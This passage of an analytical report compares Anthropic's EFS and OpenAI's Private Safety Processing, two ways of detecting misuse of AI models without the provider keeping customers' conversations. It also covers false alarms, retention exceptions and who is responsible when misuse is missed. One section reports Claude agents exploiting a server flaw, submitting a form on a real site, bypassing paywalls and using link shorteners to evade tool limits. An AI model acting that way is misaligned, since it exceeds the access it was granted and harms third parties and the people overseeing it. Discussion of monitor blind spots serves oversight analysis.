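| The same software uses a higher alarm threshold, with 0.001% false alarms | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| Better software has 0.001% false alarms and still detects 80% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Only 2 sessions are malicious | 1 or 2 | 100 | 2% |

Reducing false alarms helps the team far more than catching the last few attackers does. The simplest way is to raise the alarm threshold, but then the software misses more malicious sessions. If suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width, cutting false alarms tenfold means catching about 12 malicious sessions instead of 16. A bank might accept that for stolen keys, which it can also detect in other ways. It would be a bad choice for biological weapons, because one missed case could matter more than a thousand hours wasted on false alarms.

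Recognising planned tests does not weaken detection, as long as someone still checks that the account, dates and targets match the plan. The bank can do this itself with information it already has, so this is probably the best place to start.

Better information in the alert would save time even with the same number of false alarms. Suppose the case includes the key and a reason, so that a five-minute check clears 80 of the 100 false alerts. The team then spends about 10 hours on quick checks of all 116 alerts and 18 hours on the 36 that remain, for a total of 28 hours instead of 58.

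Combining related alerts would also help. If the 16 true alerts came from two thieves and the 100 false ones from ten teams with unusual jobs, the analysts would have 12 investigations instead of 116. Five in six would still be false alarms, but 12 investigations a month is manageable.

### Can customers correct the detector?

Customers can probably tell Anthropic that an alert was wrong, but it is unclear what Anthropic does with that feedback. Abdullahi says that security teams report back but doesn't say in what form. Pogorelec writes that Anthropic may not train on customers' stored data, so it can't simply add the mistaken cases to its training data.

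A bare verdict of "true" or "false" would still be useful. If a hundred companies like the one in the example each returned 116 verdicts a month, Anthropic would have 11,600, enough to see which categories produce the most false alarms and adjust their thresholds. But verdicts alone wouldn't explain why the software was wrong. A customer could describe the error in general terms, for example that the software mistakes the bank's fraud training for real fraud, and Anthropic could write its own test cases from the description.

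Anthropic would have to be careful about letting a customer's verdicts change that customer's alerts. An employee who misused Claude and also handled the alerts could gradually stop the system from flagging the misuse by marking every alert as false. A second person should approve at least some of the verdicts.

### What early users say

The published reactions are favourable, but they are more about control of the data than the quality of the alerts. Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco whom Pogorelec quotes, says EFS lets customers keep sensitive data in their own environments while preserving "the specialized safety mechanisms frontier capabilities require". Cisco's opinion carries some weight because it makes security products, but Santos doesn't mention any alerts.

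In Anthropic's September announcement, FIS, which runs payment and banking systems, welcomes "routing flags directly to our security team". FIS also tests Anthropic's models against its own systems through Project Glasswing, and if EFS monitored those tests, they could easily trigger alerts that look like attacks. Another customer values control over what happens after the software detects something.

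Anthropic chose the September statements, and Santos's was probably part of the launch material too. The September customers did not yet have access to the product they were describing, and several wrote about what it "will" do. None of them reports how many alerts a team receives, how many are false or how long an alert takes to investigate.

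## What can Anthropic still see, keep and do?

Anthropic claimed in September that EFS offers "the privacy of zero data retention". That is mostly true of privacy from Anthropic, apart from an unresolved exception for flagged conversations, but less true of privacy from everyone else, because EFS creates a record that wouldn't exist under Legacy ZDR.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone who sends private data to an AI service should ask where the service stores it, how long it keeps it and what it does with it. Under Legacy ZDR, Anthropic didn't store the data, which largely answered the other two questions, but under EFS all three have to be answered separately.

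### Four meanings of "zero data retention"

| What a customer might expect | Legacy ZDR | 30-day retention rule | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds no copy | Yes, except for flagged content and legal duties | No | Yes, after the transfer, but the same exceptions may apply |
| Anthropic's staff can't read the text | Yes, except perhaps flagged content | No, a few approved reviewers can | Yes |
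| Anthropic's machines don't read the text | No | No | No, and monitoring software reads it again later |
| Anthropic doesn't train on the text | Yes, unless the customer agrees | Yes for Claude models, but it may improve its safeguards | Yes for both models and classifiers |

Machines already read the text under ZDR, but EFS adds a second reading, for a purpose the user didn't ask for. This could matter to a consultancy that has promised to use clients' files only for the clients' own projects, though it may not matter to a bank whose rules concern which people see a document.

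Anthropic's promise to keep staff out of customer conversations has become firmer since September, when it said only that EFS "required" no human review. Pogorelec describes a beta in which only automated safety systems at Anthropic can access the conversations. Employees can still see anything a customer chooses to send them, for example in a support request.

Anthropic promises on its API retention page not to train models on "retained data" without express permission. Read literally, this doesn't cover text in the customer's bucket, because Anthropic hasn't retained it. In Pogorelec's account of EFS, the promise covers the information wherever it is, and a customer should ask for that broader wording in its contract.

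Even a conversation held only in memory may count as a stored copy. One Claude API feature, message threads, holds a conversation in encrypted memory and deletes it within an hour of its last use. Anthropic never writes the conversation to permanent storage, yet it lists the feature as ineligible for ZDR. By the same standard, EFS would not be zero retention if Anthropic held a conversation in memory for an hour before sending it to the customer's bucket.

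### The two-year exception

Under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement" on the same page, Anthropic reserves the right, even with ZDR, to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and any data that the law requires it to keep. For flagged conversations, this conflicts with Anthropic's statement, in an article on EFS that Pogorelec cites, that neither it nor its cloud partners keep copies after the transfer.

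The heading suggests that the exception applies to EFS. Anthropic lists EFS among the three arrangements on the page, calls it "EFS ZDR" and doesn't exempt it. But the sentence mentions only "ZDR or HIPAA arrangements", so it may predate EFS. Keeping the text would also be less useful to Anthropic if no employee could read it, although software could still compare it with later requests.

Whether Anthropic can keep flagged text may depend on which system flagged it. When a real-time classifier flags a request, the text is already on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic could keep it. When the cross-request monitor finds a pattern, the conversations are in the customer's bucket, and Anthropic would have to copy them back. That would contradict the design of EFS much more directly, so if the exception survives, it probably covers only what the real-time classifiers flag.

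Even a low flagging rate could leave Anthropic with a lot of text. Suppose a bank has 100,000 sessions a month and the classifiers flag 1% of them. Anthropic could keep 1,000 sessions a month and would hold about 24,000 after two years. These figures are invented, but 1% is not extreme, since Anthropic said at launch that an older model took over in "under 5%" of sessions. It isn't clear whether every such session counts as flagged for retention.

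The flagged sessions would also be unusually sensitive. They might include a penetration tester's notes on weaknesses in the bank's systems, a drug company's toxicity data, or attack logs a law firm is studying to defend an accused hacker.

Even on the worst reading, companies with Legacy ZDR are no less protected from Anthropic on this point under EFS than they were before. But a company that joins EFS because it has read that Anthropic keeps no copies could be making a false promise to its clients. Until Anthropic resolves the conflict, customers should assume the exception applies. They could ask for a contract term that excludes it, or at least one that requires Anthropic to tell them which conversations it has kept.

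The exception on this page applies only to the platforms where Anthropic is the data processor. Customers of Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude have to ask their cloud provider what it can see, keep and do.

### What else Anthropic keeps

Anthropic keeps classifier results under its ZDR agreements and uses them to help enforce its Usage Policy, the rules on what customers may do with Claude. Its article on these agreements doesn't mention EFS or give a retention period for the results. EFS customers should expect Anthropic to keep and use their results too, because the real-time classifiers work the same way for them.

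A classifier result may contain only a category, a score and a time, but a series of results can still hint at what a customer is working on. If a drug company opened a new workspace and the biology classifier flagged a hundred requests there in a week, someone who saw only the results could guess that the company had started a sensitive research project.

Safety Cases could leave Anthropic with a similar record. When a bank buys Claude directly, Anthropic's software creates the cases, so Anthropic could count them by customer and type without keeping any text. Anthropic says flags go "directly to the customer", but that doesn't rule this out. The bank should ask whether Anthropic keeps copies of the cases or a count of them.

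Some account data also has its own retention rules. Anthropic keeps the data in its Compliance API's activity feed for six years. If a company turns on metrics logging in Claude Code, Anthropic may keep usage statistics even under Legacy ZDR. Companies that build products on Claude can create profiles of their end customers. Anthropic keeps these profiles until the company deletes them. They contain no prompts or answers, but a company that has promised its clients anonymity should check what it puts in them.

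A customer's own encryption key may not cover everything. Anthropic's guide to these keys lists "what Anthropic can preserve outside your key" as a topic to read before setting one up.

### Blocking, suspension and withdrawal

EFS changes who investigates suspicious activity, but Anthropic still decides what its models may be used for. The real-time classifiers can block a bank's request even if the bank's security team has reviewed and approved the work. Anthropic also warns customers with special permission for security work that its models may still refuse permitted tasks and its classifiers may still block them.

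The interim ZDR terms leave Anthropic's enforcement powers intact and don't limit withdrawal of the arrangement to cases of misuse. The EFS contract could be more favorable to customers, but a customer should check it before moving important work to Fable.

Suspending an account is the most serious of these powers. With an EFS customer, Anthropic would have only the classifier results, the number and timing of requests, and whatever the customer's security team reported, which is less evidence than it had in the 2025 espionage campaign. It might suspend a bank whose own testers had produced hundreds of alarming scores, or fail to cut off a thief whose scores looked ordinary.

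A wrongly suspended customer has the evidence to clear itself but may not be free to share it. The bank could show Anthropic its testers' conversations, but a law firm might have to choose between disclosing a client's privileged documents and losing access to the model. As a compromise, an independent reviewer cleared by the firm could read the conversations and give Anthropic only a conclusion. Companies should settle that procedure in advance, because a suspension could stop every program they run on Claude.

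### Custody with a standing right to read

Critics accept that the data moves to the customer but object to calling the arrangement zero data retention (ZDR). MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents, argued that the label overstates how far the data is from Anthropic's reach. It called the arrangement "closer to zero data custody", with Anthropic keeping standing permission to read the data. The Business Index joked in *Anthropic Reverses Data Policy As Customers Push Back Before IPO* (2026) that the data had "just moved rooms".

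MindStudio's description is accurate for customers who buy directly from Anthropic, but on Bedrock and the Google-managed version, the cloud provider's software reads the conversations. The joke about rooms understates the change, because the customer can now see who accesses the data, control that access and delete the data. But the critics are right about the label, because a client who hears "zero data retention" will probably assume that nobody keeps the conversation. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* avoided that confusion by adding in its headline that some of the data would be analysed.

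Wells Fargo says in Anthropic's announcement that separating custody of the data from misuse detection is "exactly what we asked for". The bank didn't mind a record being kept, but it objected to an outsider holding it. That makes sense for a large bank, which already has to keep many of its employees' business messages and has staff to guard them.

EFS is less suitable for organisations that would rather have no record at all. Help Net Security points out that the companies Anthropic consulted were a self-selected group of large buyers, not a representative sample of the market. A small law firm may have nobody to guard an archive of its clients' secrets, in which case Legacy ZDR with an older model offers it more privacy than EFS.

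Another customer in the announcement went further than Wells Fargo and said the logs "don't go anywhere else unless we want them to". This is only loosely true, because customers who agree to EFS agree to let the monitoring software read their logs.

### What custody protects against

The benefit of holding the record depends on who is trying to get it. The table applies to a customer that buys directly from Anthropic and keeps no other logs of its conversations.

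| Event | 30-day retention rule | Legacy ZDR | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the conversations in Anthropic's storage | Gets about a month of conversations, plus older flagged ones | Gets flagged conversations only | Gets flagged conversations, if the two-year exception applies |
| A thief takes over the monitoring software's access | Gets about a month of conversations | Finds no monitoring record | Gets whatever the software may read in the bucket |
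| A thief watches requests as Anthropic's servers process them | Sees new requests | Sees new requests | Sees new requests |
| A thief breaks into the customer's cloud storage | Finds no record | Finds no record | Gets the whole record, if the thief can also use the key |
| A court orders the customer to produce its Claude conversations | Customer may have to request them from Anthropic | Customer has none to produce | Customer may have to produce the record |

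EFS helps most against a breach of Anthropic's storage (the first row). In October 2026, eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* reported a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no conversations.

EFS only partly removes the risk in the second row. If Anthropic's monitoring software can open hundreds of customers' buckets, its credentials are a very attractive target. Anyone who stole them could read many companies' records without breaking into any of those companies. Customers can reduce the damage by deleting old conversations, though this somewhat weakens misuse detection, and by raising an alarm when the software opens far more files than usual. They can also cut off its access without waiting for Anthropic.

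Keeping the data with the customer protects well against a curious or careless Anthropic employee, who no longer has an archive to search, but it shifts that risk to the customer's own staff. A bank administrator who wants to read colleagues' conversations can now find them in the bank's storage bucket, whereas under Legacy ZDR none were stored.

If an American court orders Anthropic to hand over a bank's past conversations, Anthropic can answer that it has only those that were flagged, if any. But American courts can also require a company to produce documents it controls but doesn't hold, and a lawyer might argue that Anthropic's permission to read the bucket amounts to control. Anthropic would have a good reply if its contract with the bank allowed the software to read the data only for safety monitoring. A company with highly sensitive cases should make sure its contract includes this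 limit.

A court could also, in principle, order Anthropic to start saving a particular customer's new conversations, because every request passes through Anthropic's servers in readable form. No storage arrangement, including Legacy ZDR, would prevent that.

The authorities can also serve a demand on the bank or its cloud provider. It is usually better for the bank to receive the demand itself than for a supplier to receive it, because the bank then knows about it and can contest it. A demand on the cloud provider is harder to prevent. The provider stores the encrypted files and usually the key, so a customer-managed key doesn't fully protect the files from a provider under a legal order.

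### What a customer can check

Customers can use their storage logs to verify most of what happens in their own cloud account. If they use their own encryption key with Claude, Anthropic says their cloud provider's audit log records every operation Anthropic performs with that key. A bank could compare these logs each week with the access it expects. A burst of decryption at midday from software that normally runs at night would be a reason to call Anthropic.

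The customer's logs don't show what happens after the software reads a file, but Anthropic logs part of it. When an EFS customer attaches its first key, Anthropic turns on Access Transparency, which provides audit logs of access to the customer's data. An Anthropic employee who opened a conversation should appear in these logs, but Anthropic produces them, so customers depend on Anthropic to record every access.

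The bank could run a more active test in a spare workspace, if Anthropic agrees. It would remove the monitoring software's permission to read the bucket, then resend a set of requests that had previously triggered a Safety Case. If another case appears, the software must be getting the text, or something derived from it, from somewhere else. If none appears, the result is consistent with Anthropic's promise but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic could hold a copy that the software doesn't use.

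Customers cannot test from outside whether Anthropic trains on their text. A bank could put an invented fact in its prompts and ask later Claude models about it, but a model trained on the fact may not repeat it when asked. The bank also cannot see whether Anthropic has kept a flagged conversation, how long it stores classifier results, or how quickly it clears its servers' memory. The customer relies on the contract for these points, and the contract gives it a remedy only if someone discovers a breach.

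An independent auditor could narrow the gap by inspecting Anthropic's systems. The auditor's most useful check would be whether the servers that read customers' records can write conversation text anywhere except back to the customer's bucket. If they can't, the promise to keep no copies depends much less on trusting individual employees. The auditor would also have to examine the real-time classifiers, because they handle the text before it reaches the bucket and the two-year exception is most likely to apply there.

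## How does OpenAI's Private Safety Processing solve the same problem?

Like Anthropic, OpenAI wants to detect misuse spread over many requests without storing its business customers' conversations. Its system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), can keep the monitored text in the customer's own storage, as EFS does. The main difference is that OpenAI automatically receives its own short alert when the software detects possible misuse.

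OpenAI previewed PSP on 19 August in the post *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its reasons are much the same as Anthropic's, and include catching agents that keep going after a user has told them to stop.

### How it works

OpenAI explains the mechanism in a public setup guide for customers. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by a consultancy that advises companies on AI, summarises the guide. Together with the preview, that summary gives this sequence:

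1. The customer prepares storage on Amazon S3 or Microsoft Azure.
2. The model answers a request, and a safety classifier checks the exchange.
3. If the classifier refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling policy happens to select it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it earlier.
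4. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy of the text.
5. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
6. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
7. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate, appeal and choose to send OpenAI relevant text.

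When the customer adds its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record. This suggests that each record has two layers of encryption and that the monitoring software needs the customer's permission to decrypt one of them. EFS monitoring also works only if the customer grants permission.

The preview doesn't explain where the software decrypts the records, but OpenAI is exploring technology that would make the location matter less. *Improving Safety with Privacy* describes safety checks that use confidential computing, in which hardware shields data from the machine's operator while software processes it. Remote attestation then lets an outsider verify which software is running. Tetali, who wrote the piece and leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, presents this as an open area of research, so PSP may not have these protections yet.

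### Keeping only part of the record

In step 3, PSP stores only the exchanges that look suspicious and a sample of the rest, while EFS stores all of the customer's traffic with the model. PSP's approach is close to the compromise that Brown and colleagues' research monitor suggests, and it leaves far less sensitive text for a thief or a court to obtain.

But most of a careful attacker's requests may never enter the record. In the earlier example, the attacker sent 64 requests that looked only slightly more suspicious than innocent ones. A classifier that referred the most suspicious 1% of innocent requests would also refer about two of the attacker's 64. Referring 5% would capture about eight, but a company with a million innocent requests a month would then store 50,000 of them instead of 10,000. A random sample would add a few more. These rates are invented, and the real classifier may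 separate the two groups much better.

The gaps also make investigation harder. The bank in the leaked-key illustration needed its full record to find the thief's 38 questions. Under PSP, most of those questions might be missing from the record. The bank could still look for unusual activity in OpenAI's usage dashboard, which has let customers filter by API key since August, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. This would help the bank date the theft, but it wouldn't show what the thief had asked.

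Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research makes a similar point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Gogia thinks PSP is feasible because security teams have long worked with derived signals, but warns that it doesn't give a company a forensic record. A company that wants one has to keep its own logs, which means holding as much text as it would under EFS.

The fixed 30-day period ensures that OpenAI's software has a month of history for the records it selected. Based on what Anthropic has published about EFS, a customer that deletes conversations after two days may prevent the monitor from detecting slower attacks. However, a PSP customer can't choose a shorter period for privacy reasons.

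### Who receives the alert?

Both OpenAI and Anthropic alert the customer. A diagram in OpenAI's preview shows customers getting the full alert and OpenAI getting a reduced version. Early coverage made PSP look like the reverse of EFS. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a safety signal sent to OpenAI, and Anthropic later described flags going directly to customers.

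OpenAI can therefore ask questions or restrict an account without waiting for the bank's security team to report misuse, and it can count alerts across all its customers. Anthropic can do the same with the results of its real-time classifiers, but it seems to depend on security teams' reports to learn about patterns across requests, unless it keeps copies of the Safety Cases. When Amazon or Google runs the safeguards, Anthropic probably learns even less.

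A category and a severity level give OpenAI little evidence for linking attacks, though. If 1,000 companies each produce ten cybersecurity alerts a month, the total is about 333 a day. If one group attacks through 20 of those companies on the same day, the total rises by 20, which is about the normal daily variation, so OpenAI would probably miss it. But if those 20 alerts are rated severe and only one alert in a hundred usually is, the normal number of severe alerts is about three a day, and 20 more would be obvious.

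Even then, OpenAI would know only that something serious had happened at many companies at once. To establish that the same group was responsible, someone would have to compare the prompts, or software would have to compare them without showing them to staff. OpenAI says it wants to catch coordination "across accounts" but doesn't say whether PSP compares the records of different customers. The research monitor that caught distributed attacks could compare everyone's requests, so whether PSP can do the same matters more than who receives the alert.

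OpenAI's signal has a drawback for customers, because false alarms go to the provider too. In the earlier example, 100 of the 116 alerts a company received in a month were false. OpenAI would see all 116, but not the text that would show whether the user was a thief or an authorised tester. If it acted on severity alone, it could suspend an innocent company, which might then have to disclose confidential prompts to win its appeal. A sensible policy would be to contact the customer before acting, unless the danger is immediate.

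The signals can also hint at what a customer is working on, but so can the classifier results that Anthropic keeps.

I expect the two designs to feel similar in daily use for an ordinary bank with a capable security team. OpenAI's seems better suited to catching a campaign that affects many customers, provided its signals are accurate. Anthropic's gives the customer more opportunity to clear up a false alarm before the provider gets involved.

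### When OpenAI can keep or read the text

PSP comes in two forms, and OpenAI reserves the right to use a third arrangement in which its staff can read flagged conversations. OpenAI describes all three on its page about API data.

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Can OpenAI's staff read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Data Retention with PSP | Customer-controlled storage | No |
| Private Retention with PSP, formerly "Eyes Off" | Encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages | Only if the law requires it |
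| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep what its classifiers flag | Yes, the flagged content |

Even under zero retention, if a classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material.

OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for a specific customer with advance written notice. It can impose Safety Retention when this is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". The page gives no such condition for Private Retention. The August promise that staff would not see even flagged content is therefore true of PSP but not of every arrangement an approved customer might end up with. A bank may need months to move a process to another model, so it has reason to ask for as much notice as possible.

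The preview and the current terms also differ on encryption. In August, OpenAI was developing an option to store text on its own infrastructure under keys that only the customer controlled. OpenAI now promises encrypted logs under Private Retention, but its description doesn't mention customer keys. Private Retention may still include them, and OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its PSP white paper for more information. Without them, a customer would rely on OpenAI's internal controls, much as customers relied on Anthropic's under the June rule.

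OpenAI also seems to use a looser definition of zero retention. It lists its main API as eligible, although a background mode writes responses to disk for about ten minutes and prompt caching may leave encrypted data on its servers for up to 24 hours. Anthropic, by contrast, excludes from zero retention a feature that holds conversations only in memory for an hour. A company that has promised clients that nothing is written to a supplier's disk should check these settings first.

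### The two systems compared

The EFS column describes the beta.

| Question | Zero Data Retention with PSP | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| What enters the monitoring record? | Referred exchanges and a sample | All prompts and responses |
| Where is it stored? | The customer's Amazon S3 or Azure storage | The customer's Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage; Azure promised |
| How long? | 30 days | The customer's choice; no published minimum |
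| Who analyses it? | OpenAI's automated systems | Software run by Anthropic, or by Amazon or Google on some platforms |
| Who controls the keys? | The customer can add a key that OpenAI also needs | The customer can add a key that the monitoring software may use |
| Who is alerted? | The customer in full; OpenAI by category and severity | The customer |
| What else does the provider learn? | An index of the stored records | Real-time classifier results and the customer's reports |
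| Can the provider's staff read the text? | No, except certain flagged images | No, though an exception for flagged text may survive |
| Which models require it? | No list on the API data page | Six Covered Models, unless the customer accepts 30-day retention or has interim ZDR |
| Who can use it? | Eligible API customers, in phases since 22 September | Eligible customers, since 23 November |

Anthropic's requirements for a given model are easier to predict, because a customer can check the Covered Models list before planning a project. OpenAI's page lists zero retention with PSP and without it as separate options but doesn't specify which models need PSP. A company that wants GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, has to ask which option applies.

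GPT-6 Astra has a separate check for misaligned agents. It runs while the agent works and can raise an alert or stop a conversation for review. Stopping an agent while it works could prevent damage that a later alert could not. The changelog doesn't connect this check to PSP or specify who does the reviewing.

Switching from Anthropic to OpenAI wouldn't restore the features that EFS customers lose. OpenAI's batch processing, file storage and hosted agents are also ineligible for zero retention, and OpenAI warns that ineligible features may store data even when a customer has zero retention turned on. A gateway that blocks these features is just as useful with OpenAI.

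PSP's rollout status is somewhat unclear. According to Convective, the phased rollout began on 22 September, but OpenAI's changelog has no entry for it through 5 November. By late November, OpenAI's data page described PSP as something customers could configure. The rollout is limited to eligible API and enterprise customers, and Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that the zero-retention terms don't cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

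### Did competition change Anthropic's policy?

OpenAI clearly saw an opportunity in the June rule. Its August post criticised "some recent frontier-model deployments" that required customers to let a provider retain sensitive content, an obvious reference to Anthropic. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* drew the same contrast between OpenAI's promise to customers and Anthropic's demand for 30 days of logs.

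The two companies' policies did differ, but less than it sounded. OpenAI also keeps logs for up to 30 days by default, and its terms now let it withdraw zero retention from particular customers. Anthropic had gone further by withdrawing zero retention from every customer who wanted its strongest models.

News of Anthropic's plan to soften the rule reportedly broke the day after OpenAI's preview, and the formal announcement followed on 1 September. The consultation on EFS had probably begun well before that, so competition explains interim ZDR better than it explains EFS. Anthropic offered interim ZDR two days before GPT-6 Astra went on sale, when a bank that had refused the June terms was about to have a strong alternative.

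Gogia described the August dispute as one over who should hold the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic lets the customer hold the case, as OpenAI wanted, and goes further by sending the customer the alert as well. Google also keeps the logs for its cybersecurity model, Gemini 4 Argon, in the customer's environment. Large customers can now reasonably expect any leading provider to offer that option, and can use it as a starting point when they negotiate over alerts and enforcement.

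## Who is responsible if the customer misses the misuse or commits it?

Under EFS, the customer investigates suspected misuse, but Anthropic can still cut off access. Leaving the investigation to the customer works best when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key, and worst when the customer is the wrongdoer, because it then has a strong incentive to ignore the alerts it receives.

### Must anyone answer an alert?

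In September, Anthropic wrote that flags go to the customer and "their people take it from there". Its announcement, Covered Models page and API retention page set no deadline for opening a Safety Case and no penalty for ignoring one. Only Abdullahi reports that the customer's team tells Anthropic what it found, without saying whether it has to. The EFS contract may well require the team to do so, so a customer should check before signing.

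Without such a duty, Anthropic would have little idea whether anyone had read an alert. If the bank fetches its alerts through the API, Anthropic's servers can record the download, but the record shows only that a program collected the file. If the bank takes them from its own bucket, any evidence of that is in the bank's logs. Anthropic might notice repeated cases about the same key if it counted the cases its software created.

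A modest rule would close most of this gap. For the most serious categories, the customer would have to tell Anthropic within, say, five working days whether it had confirmed the misuse, ruled it out or was still investigating. It would not have to reveal any prompts, and Anthropic could call any customer that didn't answer. A dishonest customer could still lie, but lying would be riskier for it than leaving the file unopened.

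### The possible wrongdoers

| Wrongdoer | Does the customer want to stop it? | Can the customer recognise it? | What remains if the customer does nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief with a stolen key | Yes | Usually | Real-time classifiers and suspension |
| An employee | Usually, but less so if the company benefits | Better than anyone else | Real-time classifiers and suspension |
| An agent that exceeds its instructions | Less so if it finished the job | Only with engineers who can follow its actions | Real-time classifiers, and fixes if Anthropic finds the same fault itself |
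| The customer itself | No | Yes | Eligibility checks, real-time classifiers and suspension |
| A client of the customer's product | Perhaps, but it would lose revenue | Often not | The same, plus a ban on that client alone |

#### A thief with a stolen key

The bank is the victim, so it has a strong reason to act, and its security team routinely replaces stolen keys. But once the bank has changed the key, its own problem is mostly over, while the retailer whose network the thief was studying is still in danger. To warn the retailer, the bank has to admit a security failure that nobody else knows about.

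The bank's existing legal duties may not help. US banks must tell their regulator within 36 hours about a computer incident that materially disrupts their operations, but a thief who asks Claude about another company's network doesn't disrupt anything at the bank.

Customers can rely less on alerts by limiting where a key works. In November, Anthropic began testing a feature that lets an organisation list up to 1,000 internet addresses or address ranges, according to its *Release notes*. The services the feature covers refuse requests from anywhere else. A thief who found a key in published code then couldn't use it from home, although an intruder already inside the bank's network still could.

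#### An employee

The bank has information that Anthropic could never have, such as that an analyst resigned last week or that the analyst's job has nothing to do with malware. Large banks also have teams that already watch for this kind of risk.

The bank's motive to act on misuse is less dependable. It wants to catch an employee who steals from it, but it may be slower to act against a trader who earns it millions or a manager who uses Claude to spy on a competitor. Senior staff may also be able to influence the investigation. Alerts about weapons or attacks on outsiders should therefore reach two departments with separate managers, such as security and legal.

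*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases within six weeks in which Anthropic reported a user to the police. In the August case, a user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as the target. Anthropic banned the account and contacted San Francisco police the following Tuesday. The user later said it was a joke, and police had made no arrest by early September.

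If an employee typed such a message in an EFS workspace, the employer would probably have to decide whether to call the police. But the employer might never hear about the message, because Anthropic's examples of what EFS monitors for do not include threats of violence.

#### An agent that exceeds its instructions

An agent that breaks the rules has often finished the job its user wanted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples from the company's own work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around a restriction on data requiring an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool.

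Some of these cases involved websites of US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, although it considers the real-world impact minimal. A customer might not disclose a similar case. If a bank's agent gets past a data vendor's paywall overnight, the analyst has a finished report in the morning, the bank has saved a fee and the vendor doesn't know. The bank's easiest response is to change the agent's settings without telling anyone.

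The bank may also misunderstand the cause. Its engineers can see what the agent did, but they can't easily tell whether a vague instruction or a fault in the model led to it. Anthropic could compare the behaviour with its own tests and change the model for everyone. If a hundred companies each blame a strange incident on their own configuration, nobody discovers that they share a problem.

Customers can help Anthropic fix faults without disclosing confidential text. An engineer could reproduce the behaviour with invented data and send that version to Anthropic. Anthropic should explicitly ask for such reports, because it might otherwise never hear about these faults.

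#### The customer or its client

An organisation that deliberately misuses Claude receives the alerts about its own misuse. It can ignore them, delete the record, and learn from them which of its methods the software detects. Protection against such an organisation therefore depends on measures that work without its cooperation.

Eligibility checks probably do much to keep out customers who would misuse the model themselves. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) explains that companies trying to copy Claude's abilities often use networks of fraudulent accounts. A front company created last month would presumably struggle to qualify for EFS. But Anthropic hasn't published its criteria, and a check at the start won't reveal whether an established company later changes owners or starts misusing the model.

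Anthropic can also suspend accounts without anyone reading their conversations. Its *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a day, so software must make most of the decisions. Anthropic would probably be more hesitant to ban a large bank, because a mistake could stop important work there and lose Anthropic a major customer.

When a company builds a product on Claude, its clients may be the ones misusing it. For example, a firm might sell contract-review software to 500 businesses, one of which uses it for fraud. If the seller receives the alert, it may not know what is normal for that client. The client knows, but it may be the culprit. Anthropic said in September that it was working to support such products under EFS, but didn't explain who would receive the alerts.

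In October, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a seller tell Anthropic which client each request is for. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that client instead of the seller's whole organisation, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Sellers can look up these restrictions, and those with access to a beta feature can get automatic notifications.

User profiles make enforcement much more practical, because Anthropic would rarely cut off 499 innocent businesses to stop one. But they also give the seller less reason to check its clients, since a ban on one client no longer threatens the seller's entire business. Anthropic also doesn't verify the details a seller provides about a client, such as its country. A banned client could return under a new profile if the seller was careless or complicit.

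### The case for leaving investigation to the customer

Anthropic agrees that people are still useful for confirming misuse and clearing false alarms. At many customers, employees are better placed to do this than Anthropic's reviewers, because they are allowed to read privileged documents and know what their colleagues normally do. An Anthropic reviewer might take an hour to assess a strange conversation that a bank's analyst could explain with one phone call.

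The best argument for EFS is that it adds monitoring and a record to investigate for customers that would otherwise have neither. A bank that can't let Anthropic hold its data, for example, won't accept Anthropic's reviewers either. If it used a Fable model under interim ZDR instead, nobody would compare its requests over time.

EFS removes an outside check on companies that would have accepted 30-day retention. If, in a hypothetical group of 100 EFS customers, 80 would otherwise have used interim ZDR and 20 would have accepted retention, EFS improves monitoring at 80 companies and removes Anthropic's reviewers at 20. It therefore makes sense to limit EFS to organisations that can't easily leave data with Anthropic.

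Critics can reply that without EFS, some of the 80 would have stayed with an older, less capable model, so EFS gives them a more dangerous model as well as a monitor. This objection is fair, and how serious it is depends on how well the real-time classifiers work, since they are the main protection if a customer ignores its alerts.

Anthropic's own monitoring can fail too, so customers' security teams shouldn't be compared with a perfect reviewer at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the bioweapon classifiers didn't run on traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and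 the recording of flagged traffic.

Although the failure didn't involve customers' conversations, it shows that a developer can have full access to the data and still not look at it. A bank that checks its own monitoring regularly might do better.

### The case against

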